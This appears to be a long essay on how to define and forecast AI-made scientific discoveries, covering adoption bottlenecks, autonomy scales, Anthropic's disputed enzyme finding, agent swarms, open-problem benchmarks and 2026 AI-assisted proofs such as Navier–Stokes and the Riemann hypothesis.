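Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton University, made the argument about adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor. They distinguish three stages: the invention of better AI methods, companies' development of products that use them, and adoption, when people take up the products and reorganise their work. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a more capable model directly advances only the first. They therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

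A month later, *AGI is not a milestone* contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and its effects on the war and world politics were almost immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI will have neither property, so a company that announced it had built AGI would give governments and businesses nothing to act on. AI discovery meets this standard better than AGI does, at least in mathematics, where anyone can check a proof in Lean. But a proof rarely has an immediate effect, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that a shortage of new findings isn't what holds science back.

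There is some evidence that bottlenecks limit what AI can contribute to science. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) points to scattered data, unequal access to infrastructure, poor incentives and the gap between machine-learning researchers and specialists in other fields. Mathematics now has a bottleneck in checking and understanding proofs. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, depended on software checks, and that one proof's author did not yet fully understand it. *A Brief History of AI for Scientific Discovery* describes the same pattern over sixty years, in which scientists use machines to deal with one bottleneck and then find a harder one. Still, some findings remove bottlenecks,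 as Amodei expects new tools like CRISPR to do.

Narayanan restated the view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. He thought companies could achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory, but said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He distinguished recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and said that none of them implies any of the others. He argued that existing models were already good enough to transform the economy over a couple of decades, as people work through obstacles such as regulation, missing practical knowledge and unreliable agents.

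His team found that over roughly two years, leading models became much more accurate, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is 70% accurate might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. A laboratory could let the first kind of agent run suitable experiments unsupervised, but would have to watch the second kind constantly.

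By November the argument had shifted slightly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, that will start its analysis from bottlenecks. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, the researchers want to know whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing. Governments can therefore partly change how slowly AI's effects arrive, which makes that slowness a less secure basis for a forecast.

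### How a gradual trend can turn steep

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), an essay on the same newsletter, explains the importance of bottlenecks using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share *p* of a job *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a drug takes 5 years to discover and 10 years to test. Discovery is a third of the job, so making it 100 times faster cuts the total from 15 years to just over 10, a speed-up of about 1.5. The same formula gives the other rows here:

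| Share of the job that AI makes 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

People usually cite the law as a reason to expect modest gains, which is right until AI does about half of the job. If AI took over one more percentage point of the job each month, the work would speed up only slightly for the first few years, then go from 9 times to 100 times its original speed in the last ten months. Research could therefore accelerate sharply even if AI's capabilities improved steadily.

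Whether a field ever gets that far depends on its slowest parts. In medicine, these include testing drugs on patients, which takes time. AI companies control much more of what their research requires, although they can still run short of computing power or real-world data. The normal-technology argument is therefore stronger against a threshold for drug discovery than against one for automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They wrote in 2025 that recursive self-improvement might have some sudden effects and that early warning of it was important. In his keynote, Narayanan defended the framework only up to the point of a sudden break, using the words "unless and until".

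Cotra questioned the speed limits themselves in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan in Asterisk. Narayanan said AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which takes time. Cotra asked what would happen if models became better at carrying over skills from fields where data is easy to collect. In that case, the limit might loosen in many industries at once, and the date would be well worth forecasting. Neither argument can settle this, but companies could measure how much on-the-job training each new generation of models needs.

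Slow adoption also doesn't protect against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They would rather strengthen hospitals, power grids and the screening of synthetic biology orders than restrict models, because they think restrictions can delay access to dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. A government building those defences still has to estimate when it will need them.

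### Systems that are not built to do science alone

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, May 2026) distinguishes a co-scientist from an autonomous scientist. An AI system is a co-scientist if people still specify the problem, operate the instruments, carry out the physical experiments or interpret the results. An autonomous scientist would complete the whole cycle without meaningful human involvement. Bisht and colleagues agree that AI systems are already useful co-scientists, and they don't dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, where software can check a proof within seconds.

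Bisht and colleagues' main example is the search for a solid electrolyte, a material that would carry ions through a battery in place of a liquid. Software can already propose materials with whatever property a researcher asks for, but someone still has to decide whether the field most needs better conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture. They think AI pushes scientists towards whichever goal is easiest to measure. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%.

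The published record also leaves out much of what chemists know, because journals seldom print failed experiments or the small adjustments that make a recipe work. In 2016, a model trained on unpublished failures did better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making a family of crystals. More published papers won't supply this knowledge, so Bisht and colleagues want laboratories to record failures and film their procedures.

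They also argue that training models to give answers people prefer pulls them towards consensus. To test this, they asked 12 leading models from four developers to suggest new hypotheses extending 102 papers in materials science and biology, then estimated how many distinct ideas each set of ten hypotheses contained. Using more models added little variety. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and one from each of ten models amounted to 3.6. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. The test did not include human experts, who might also cluster around the obvious next steps, so the lack of variety may not be specific to AI.

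The last problem is that agents often fail to change course when the evidence demands it. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence 68% of the time and revised a refuted belief in only 26% of cases. The choice of underlying model explained 41.4% of the variation in success, and the surrounding software only 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues conclude that better software around the model won't fix the failures. But the result also suggests that a better model might, which weakens their claim that the problems go beyond scale. They make a good case that the systems they examined have these weaknesses, but are less convincing when they argue that the weaknesses will persist until developers change the basic design.

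### Which of these premises 2026 has tested

The paper set mathematics aside, so the autumn's proofs don't refute it. But OpenAI's unit distance result seems to weaken its premise about consensus, because the result went against what the field expected. A model trained on accepted ideas can evidently overturn one when it can check its reasoning. This suggests that slow and ambiguous feedback is a more serious obstacle in the natural sciences than training on consensus, and that such training matters most where feedback is poor.

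In July, Narayanan had made a broader claim about creativity, saying that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between distant fields that people associate with great discoveries. He allowed for a few counterexamples and called his explanations hypotheses. He illustrated the point with a quip from Patel, who by November had shortened his own timelines, partly because of AI's progress in mathematics. Narayanan reasoned that AI does best on tasks with checkable answers, and that creativity can't be checked. But a computer can check the proof that a creative idea leads to, even if nobody can score the idea itself. His claim now looks too pessimistic about mathematics, but it could still be right about fields without such a check.

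VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results that AI systems helped produce over ten days in November, including a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity. Mathematicians can rely on the proof now, but physicists still have to find out whether the framework describes the world.

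Evidence on judgement has mostly favoured the sceptics. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' reports. According to the essay on the experiment, the agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of one budget unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction.

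These experiments ran entirely on computers, so a lack of laboratory equipment can't explain the failures. But there were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the reports and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the organisers, as they acknowledge, are also well known for doubting that AI progress will be explosive. The organisers plan to repeat the test with newer models, and a series of results would be much more informative than this one.

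### A line drawn by convention

*AutoResearch AI*, a 2026 survey of research automation, concludes that greater autonomy is more credible where a computer can run the work and check it quickly than where a claim depends on physical experiments or delayed results. If so, fields may reach the threshold for AI discovery many years apart, and any single date for "science" will be somewhat arbitrary because it averages over them.

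An arbitrary line can still be useful. The risks of high blood pressure rise smoothly, but doctors choose a cut-off because they have to decide whom to treat. The distinction drawn by Bisht and colleagues could work the same way. Observers could record which of the four tasks people still do in each field, and forecasters could date each change. VentureBeat wrote that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", but it also noted that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, so the systems it described were still co-scientists by the standard of Bisht and colleagues.

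Anyone who proposes a threshold should also explain the reason for it. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, advises anyone predicting a sudden change to name the milestone that will trigger it and explain why. The prediction "AI will interpret its own battery experiments, so laboratories can run them overnight" meets that standard, unlike "AI will make discoveries", and it also suggests what to prepare for.

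### The Turing test

OpenAI began its November 2025 forecast by recalling how the popular version of the Turing test "went whooshing by". People had talked about the test for decades as impossibly remote. Then it felt close, and then AI had passed it, and many at the company found it "a little strange how much daily life just kept going". The Riemann hypothesis was at least as famous a target among mathematicians, and its proof has so far made little visible difference to anyone else's life.

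One explanation is that the test measured the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that systems can pass such tests without the humanlike understanding the tests were meant to detect. This objection applies less to discovery, because a correct new result is valuable however the system arrived at it.

Another explanation is that the effects came later and from many directions. OpenAI described the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it as "immense", which implies that much of the effect was still to come. Narayanan mentions that AI has made it much easier to file lawsuits, which creates more work for lawyers. This is a consequence of software that writes fluently, but it would not have been noticeable when a model first passed for human.

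A delay between discovery and use can make a milestone more useful to forecast. If AI finds a promising drug in 2027 and trials take ten years, health services have until 2037 to prepare for it, and a regulator that wants faster trials knows to start work early. But forecasters need a rough idea of how long the delay will be. Drug trials have a long record they can use, while the history of pure mathematics offers little guidance. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for over two thousand years before cryptographers put them to wide practical use in the 1970s.

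## What counts as a discovery made by an AI

Forecasters need to settle what counts as an AI discovery before they can predict when one will happen or how long its effects will take to arrive. An AI discovery has to be new, correct, significant and due mainly to the AI, and a result can meet any three of these conditions and fail the fourth.

### How each condition can fail

It is hard to be sure that a result is new. In their report on agent swarms, Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that calling a result new only means that nobody found an earlier version in the literature the searchers could reach. They cite a tool for checking the novelty of mathematical results that found nothing when the earlier source was outside the collections it searched. A rediscovery can still be strong evidence of ability, as in Patel's proposed test with data from before 1700, but it adds nothing to what people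 know.

Correctness is easiest to establish in mathematics, where the main risk is that the computer has checked the wrong statement. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a research swarm in which the proof checker Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition, so the agents had not proved what they were supposed to. In another project, a human reviewer noticed that a statement held only because the zero function was the only object it covered. Looking for such mismatches is much less work than checking the proof. Proofs that only people have checked can also have undetected problems, and researchers relied on the generalized quantum Stein's lemma for thirteen years before anyone found a gap in its proof.

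Significance is harder to judge, since even expert reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly. The level of significance required may also affect the date of the threshold more than any other condition. If any new fact is enough, the robot Adam reached the threshold in 2009 with its findings about yeast genes. Requiring a Nobel Prize may delay the date by decades, because the committee may take that long to decide.

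The main contribution isn't the AI's if people supplied the decisive idea or if the system had access to someone else's unpublished version, a possibility that also came up in the dispute over credit for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Specialists can judge the other three conditions largely from the result, but for this one they need to know what people told the system, what data it trained on and how many attempts failed. Often only the company that ran the system has those records.

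### Levels of autonomy

One way to describe the human share of the work is to rate the system's autonomy. King uses six levels:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | Carries out the calculations and searches it is given | Form the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1. Task | Does one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task, supply the data and interpret the result |
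| 2. Workflow | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the research and step in repeatedly |
| 3. Closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments, then updates its model, within a set question | Set the objective, the permitted actions and the limits |
| 4. Research programme | Forms its own subsidiary questions and investigates them within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
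| 5. Open-ended | Identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Nothing in the discovery process itself |

King warns that the levels "do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit". A level 3 system may make an important discovery, and a level 5 system may produce work that is trivial or wrong. A company might also keep a very capable system under close supervision for legal or safety reasons, which would lower its level without making it worse at science. He therefore wants people to report autonomy separately from reliability and the importance of the results.

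The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. The top level in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, is L4, for systems whose results determine their next step, which is roughly King's level 3. In *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for chemistry, an L4 agent must also choose its own research questions and revise its agenda as evidence comes in, which falls somewhere between King's levels 4 and 5. A company that announced a "level 4 AI scientist" could mean either.

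The AI Scientist, a program from 2024, shows that a system can be highly autonomous without making major discoveries. It takes a machine-learning project from the first idea to a finished paper, and the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* rates it L4. King, however, describes the insights from such systems as largely incremental. The survey also marks the ratings that nobody outside the development team has checked.

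### Whether a discoverer has to understand

In 1974, farmers digging a well near Xi'an, China, struck pieces of the Terracotta Army. Most people would say that the farmers came across it and that archaeologists made the scientific discovery. Duede and Friedman use this case in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* to introduce a view they call cognitivism, which holds that the difference lies in the discoverer's mental abilities.

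The philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini argues that AI systems can't make discoveries. In her view, a finding counts as a discovery only if it expresses the finder's competence in the field, for example through sound reasoning or an ability to explain why the finding matters. The finder also needs some insight into that competence. AI models seem to fall short because their workings are opaque. Nobody can be sure whether a model picked out the features that matter or some accident of its training data, and if it gives reasons, nobody can tell whether those reasons led it to the result.

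Duede and Friedman reply with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student monitoring the output of a new radio telescope, she noticed "scruff" in the signal from one patch of sky. She couldn't explain it or say whether it conflicted with any theory, but she could see that it differed from everything else on the chart. She gathered more data and took it to her supervisor, Antony Hewish, and the source turned out to be the first known pulsar. If discovery required the kind of competence that Bergamaschi Ganapini describes, Bell Burnell would not have discovered the pulsar, which Duede and Friedman consider absurd.

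One proposal is that a discoverer is whoever reveals or bridges a gap in knowledge. Jocelyn Bell Burnell revealed one when she detected the first pulsar. The palaeontologists who found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil with features of both fish and land animals, bridged a gap that biologists already knew about. Farmers who expose buried statues do neither, because they do it by accident.

Their main AI example is FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, and its work on a packing problem. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A standard rule puts each item wherever it leaves the least spare room. FunSearch looked for something better by repeating three steps:

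1. A language model writes a short program that scores the available bins.
2. A second program packs sample items using those scores and counts the bins.
3. The best scoring programs go back to the model as examples to improve on.

After about a million rounds, FunSearch produced a rule for packing bins tightly while avoiding gaps too small to use. Duede and Friedman credit the AI system with discovering the rule, because its designers could not have found it alone.

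Their argument does more to weaken cognitivism than to establish their own account. Noticing that one signal differed from the others and deciding to follow it up is arguably a competence too, though a modest one. They also say that a calculator isn't a discoverer because it only speeds up work that people could in principle do, but a mathematician could in principle have found the packing rule too.

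Some scientists object that a discoverer needs standing in the scientific community, which might mean being trusted as an inquirer or being able to give and ask for reasons. Duede and Friedman concede that most current AI systems lack such standing, and they don't suggest giving them prizes. But they regard standing as a custom that could change.

Everyone in this debate could agree that people posed the packing problem and wrote the program that scored the attempts, that the model wrote the winning rule, and that the rule was new. They would disagree only about whether to call the AI its discoverer, and a forecaster doesn't have to settle that. Understanding still matters, because if AI separates it from discovery, the number of discoveries could rise quickly while human understanding grows much more slowly. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) points out that philosophers could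 treat discovery and understanding as a single practice as long as people did both.

### Anthropic's enzyme finding

Anthropic set up a biology laboratory in spring 2026 and announced its first result on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The company said that Claude, its AI model, had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Accounts of Claude's role varied from the start. The headline of a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026), described Claude as helping with the discovery, while Bassi (2026) wrote in Smithsonian's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the AI had worked mostly on its own.

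*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, tests whether a language model reading genetic data can itself notice oddities that the usual searches miss. Biologists usually search large genetic databases with software that sorts enzymes by features chosen in advance, so anything odd outside those features goes unnoticed unless an expert happens to look at it. As a test case, Yoon and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and are widely used in biotechnology.

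According to *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, the search began with a single prompt asking for interesting new reverse transcriptases. About 950 AI agents worked in parallel for 21 hours. They went through nearly 200,000 of the enzymes, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and chose 20 of those for closer study. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats in the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme in a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats and searched the literature, then flagged the system as new and passed it to people for review.

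Anthropic calls the system ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring partner gene and an array of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. Scientists at the company then did all the laboratory work. They found that the array is active when the phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria and that it produces distinct short RNAs. CRISPR also has repeats and short RNAs, and its RNAs guide a protein to its target, so ART might work similarly. But nobody yet knows what ART's RNAs target, what the partner gene does or what the whole system is for, and there is no evidence that it can edit genes.

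Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, reviewed the material and called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to a discovery in biology. Other biologists were angry at the claim. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who said finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

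CRISPR's history partly supports each side, because biologists first noticed it as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA, but it became important only after others worked out its function. On Duede and Friedman's account, Claude could count as revealing a gap, much as Bell Burnell did, provided no one had already revealed it.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes the claim that Claude discovered the enzyme system. He told the New York Times that his team had already found the same pattern. *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, says he had worked on the system for four years. His team often used Claude in that work and gave it important findings, so he suspects that Anthropic's system learned from his conversations. Anthropic denies this, but Mestre has said he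 will stop using Claude anyway.

Mestre raises two separate objections. If his team found the pattern first, the finding isn't new, even if Claude reached it independently. If Claude learned from his conversations, it contributed less than Anthropic believes, even if nobody had published the pattern.

Yoon and colleagues report that the agents' transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats directly in the DNA, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. This is evidence against the simplest version of Mestre's suspicion, that the model just recalled his answer. It doesn't rule out a subtler influence, since a model trained on his conversations might be quicker to treat such repeats as interesting. Anthropic could let an outside auditor check the training data for Mestre's work, or repeat the DNA search with a model trained before his team began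 discussing the system with Claude.

| Condition | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| New | The agent's literature search found no match, but Mestre says his team had already found the pattern | Disputed |
| Correct | Laboratory tests show that the array is active and produces distinct RNAs | Met, for the limited claim that the system exists and is active |
| Significant | Nobody knows the system's function, though Zhang thinks it deserves study | Too early to tell |
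| Due mainly to the AI | An agent noticed the repeats, while people chose the enzyme family and ran the experiments | Probably met for the noticing, if Anthropic is right about the training data |

The finding clearly meets only one condition, and only for a modest claim. The project as a whole is around level 2 on King's scale, because people controlled the research and ran every experiment.

### Agents without a set problem

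The swarms of agents that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran in September 2026 had much more freedom than FunSearch. FunSearch needed a set problem and an evaluator, a program that scores each attempt, but the swarms had neither. The agents decided which problems were worth solving within a scope as narrow as one topic or as wide as a whole field.

The agents usually assembled their own collection of papers, and the prompt required an agent with no memory of the work to review every result. The researchers chose topics from the agents' lists and decided when the agents should write up their results, but they did not correct the science.

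Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both available to the public, through subscriptions costing $800 a month in total. At pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000. The runs produced 45 potential papers, of which 22 were complete drafts and the rest were notes or parts of a longer summary. Of the 45, 22 were on mixed-integer nonlinear programming, a branch of optimization. The agents also proposed eight programmes of experiments in catalysis, but no one has carried out any of them.

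A few drafts claim to settle published conjectures, and Lean has verified some of those proofs, although the researchers had not yet checked that the formal statements match the drafts. Most of the work consists of advances such as sharper bounds. Gusev and Bernal Neira judge most of it to be solid research of ordinary importance, based on a partial reading rather than a measurement.

One episode shows why that reading matters. The agents built a tool that produces lower bounds for optimization problems and certificates that a separate program can check, and they reported success on 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent then found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents withdrew the claim, repaired the tool and reduced the count to 203. It is encouraging that they caught the error before any person had looked at the work, but a forecaster who counted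 results on the first day would have overstated them by about a third.

The researchers estimate that a full review would take months. They assume three working days for each of 53 items, including the catalysis proposals, or about 160 working days for one person.

These runs come close to King's level 4, apart from the lack of laboratory work, so they were much more autonomous than the enzyme project. But none of their results has attracted nearly as much attention. The AI's share of the work is easier to establish, because the researchers published their prompts and the agents' unedited output. Nobody has had time to check most of the results for novelty or correctness.

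### What benchmarks of open problems measure and miss

Using benchmarks would save forecasters some of this checking. But *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for the field, identifies the main constraint on autonomous science as the gap between AI's performance on closed-ended scientific questions and on open-ended research. Scores on closed-ended questions are also nearing the maximum. When Epoch AI's original FrontierMath benchmark appeared in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of its research-level problems. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a later set.

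A benchmark of open problems asks for something that nobody has published, so it tests novelty and correctness together. It also gives some evidence of significance, because someone cared enough to pose the question. The raw number of "solutions" can still be very misleading, as a screening of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős showed. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, an AI system worked through 700 of these problems and flagged 212 candidate solutions. The results shrank at each stage of checking:

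- Graders assessed 200 of the candidates and found 63 correct.
- They judged only 13 to be meaningful answers to the question.
- Most of those 13 were rediscoveries, which leaves at most six new solutions.

The checking may also be incomplete. Another system collected about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers, and automated grading selected 77 of its results. Experts reviewed only 15, and one result later turned out to be already known.

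Open-problem benchmarks also don't test whether a system can choose a question. Nobody could have listed the first pulsar or the ART repeats as open problems, because before they were noticed, nobody knew there was anything to ask about. In Duede and Friedman's terms, such benchmarks measure how well a system bridges gaps but not how well it reveals them. A system could therefore solve every problem on the list and still be poor at noticing anomalies, which is how a good deal of work in biology and astronomy begins.

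It is hard to tell from a benchmark score how much people helped the AI unless the organisers record that help. If people choose the promising problems, restart the failed runs and select the best answers, the score measures the combined work of the people and the AI. Organisers could fix this by publishing every attempt, including the failures, along with everything people contributed.

### A definition that a forecaster could resolve

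In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) want researchers to turn ideas such as novelty, surprise and understanding into objectives that a computer can calculate and that don't assume a human scientist. Until someone does this, a forecasting question has to rely on judges and on events that anyone can observe.

A workable question would ask whether an AI system will announce a scientific discovery by a given date. Three specialists with no stake in the result would decide, and the answer would be yes if they agreed on all of the following:

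- **New.** Nobody had published the result before the AI's work began, and nobody produces an earlier publication within six months of the announcement.
- **Correct.** For a theorem, Lean accepts the proof and a specialist confirms that the formal statement matches the claim. For an experimental finding, a laboratory unconnected with the developer reproduces it.
- **Significant.** The result settles a question that specialists had described in print as open at least five years earlier, or three independent groups publish work that builds on it within two years.
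- **Due mainly to the AI.** Complete records show that the system produced the decisive idea. People gave it no more than a field or a question, resources and help with carrying out experiments, and it had no access to unpublished work containing the idea.

The numbers are a matter of judgement, and forecasters who want a higher bar can raise them as long as they do so before anyone knows the outcome. The second route to significance covers discoveries like that of pulsars, which did not answer an existing question.

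On this definition, unpublished earlier work counts against novelty only if the AI had access to it, because the question is what AI can do, not who deserves credit. So if Mestre's team never published the pattern, and his conversations weren't used in Claude's training, the enzyme finding could still qualify. An outside laboratory would also have to reproduce the finding, and other groups would have to build on it.

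Under this definition, people could recognise that an AI had crossed the threshold, but only after a delay. A theorem that settles an old question could qualify within about six months, while an unexpected laboratory finding might take two years. Forecasters should still predict the date of the announcement, because the AI already had the ability by then.

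## Discoveries in mathematics and theoretical computer science

In April 2026, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* that there was "no generally accepted case" of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except in highly constrained domains where a computer searches a space fixed in advance. They thought this had to change soon, because AI was improving so fast that many people expected it to match the best mathematicians within a decade. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture came the next month, and by the end of November AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

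### From AlphaEvolve to the summer of 2026

Two of the exceptions that Barkeshli and colleagues had in mind were Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve. Both repeatedly improve computer programs that they can score automatically. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to find a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method dating from 1969. The approach suits problems in which a better answer gets a higher score, but it is much less useful for proving a famous conjecture because nobody knows how to score a partial proof.

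The unit distance result was of a different kind, but not everyone was impressed. Improve the News' *OpenAI Reportedly Cracks 80-Year-Old Math Conjecture* presents both the view that it was a turning point and the view that OpenAI had oversold it. In June, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Live Science that AI models were "doing things that humans know how to do already". He compared them to chess computers in the years before Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

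On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an employee had told Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". The hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, an infinite set of points, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic said it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a full proof. The hypothesis was proved three months later, which doesn't by itself show whether Anthropic was right about the techniques.

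These are the main results that followed:

| Published in 2026 | Result | Who ran the system | Who posed or chose the problem | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations can break down | OpenAI | On the Clay Mathematics Institute's list since 2000; OpenAI staff chose it | Lean |
| 26 October | The local smoothing conjecture is true | OpenAI | Christopher Sogge posed it in 1991 | Lean |
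| 26 October | The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI | Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi posed it in 1999 | Lean |
| Early November | The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is true | Physical Superintelligence, a startup, using an Anthropic model | Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed it | Lean and human experts |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic | Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859; Alpöge chose it | Lean |
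| 24 November | The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false, and linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm | OpenAI | Both are long-standing questions in optimization | Lean, for the Hirsch result |

### What the Navier–Stokes proof established

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. They treat the fluid as filling space continuously, with no separate molecules. For a fluid of constant density, they can take this form:

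∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure, *ν* is its viscosity (its internal friction) and *f* is any outside force. The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed.

Engineers use these equations to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. But mathematicians didn't know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. They call such a breakdown a singularity or blowup. Viscosity makes a blowup harder to produce because friction tends to smooth out the motion.

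OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its total energy stays finite. A vortex forms and spirals inward, stretching as its core shrinks and its speed grows without limit.

A motion that blows up is easy to write down, and the equation can then be used to calculate the force *f* that would produce it. Usually that force becomes infinite too, so the calculation proves nothing about how the fluid behaves under an ordinary force. It is much harder to find a motion for which the other terms in the equation become enormous but cancel almost exactly, so that the force stays smooth.

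The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prize, accepts a proof of any of four statements. Statements A and B are that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, while C and D are that a fluid can break down under a smooth force. OpenAI's system proved C and D. The proof leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. This matters to specialists because most of them usually leave the force out, as Howlett reports in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. They had assumed the force made no difference to whether a fluid could break down.

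The result has no immediate practical use, since real fluids are made of molecules and can't move infinitely fast.

### The human work behind it

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the ideas behind the proof. In 2013, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found strong evidence of a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. Their fluid was in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spun in opposite directions. The walls might have caused the blowup, whereas the Clay problem concerns a fluid without walls. Most researchers then followed Hou and Luo in using computer simulations to look for blowups.

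Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser, Diego Córdoba, took another route, adding together an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, to make a new solution that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so their method did not meet the requirements of the Clay problem.

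OpenAI's system supplied the missing step. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society (2026) called the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics, but said it followed a strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng.

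### How the agents found it

OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September it heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and its staff decided to try the model on all the open ones and a few other problems. They ran it as groups of agents that could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. The work went as follows:

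1. Staff gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluids stay smooth while others looked for a breakdown.
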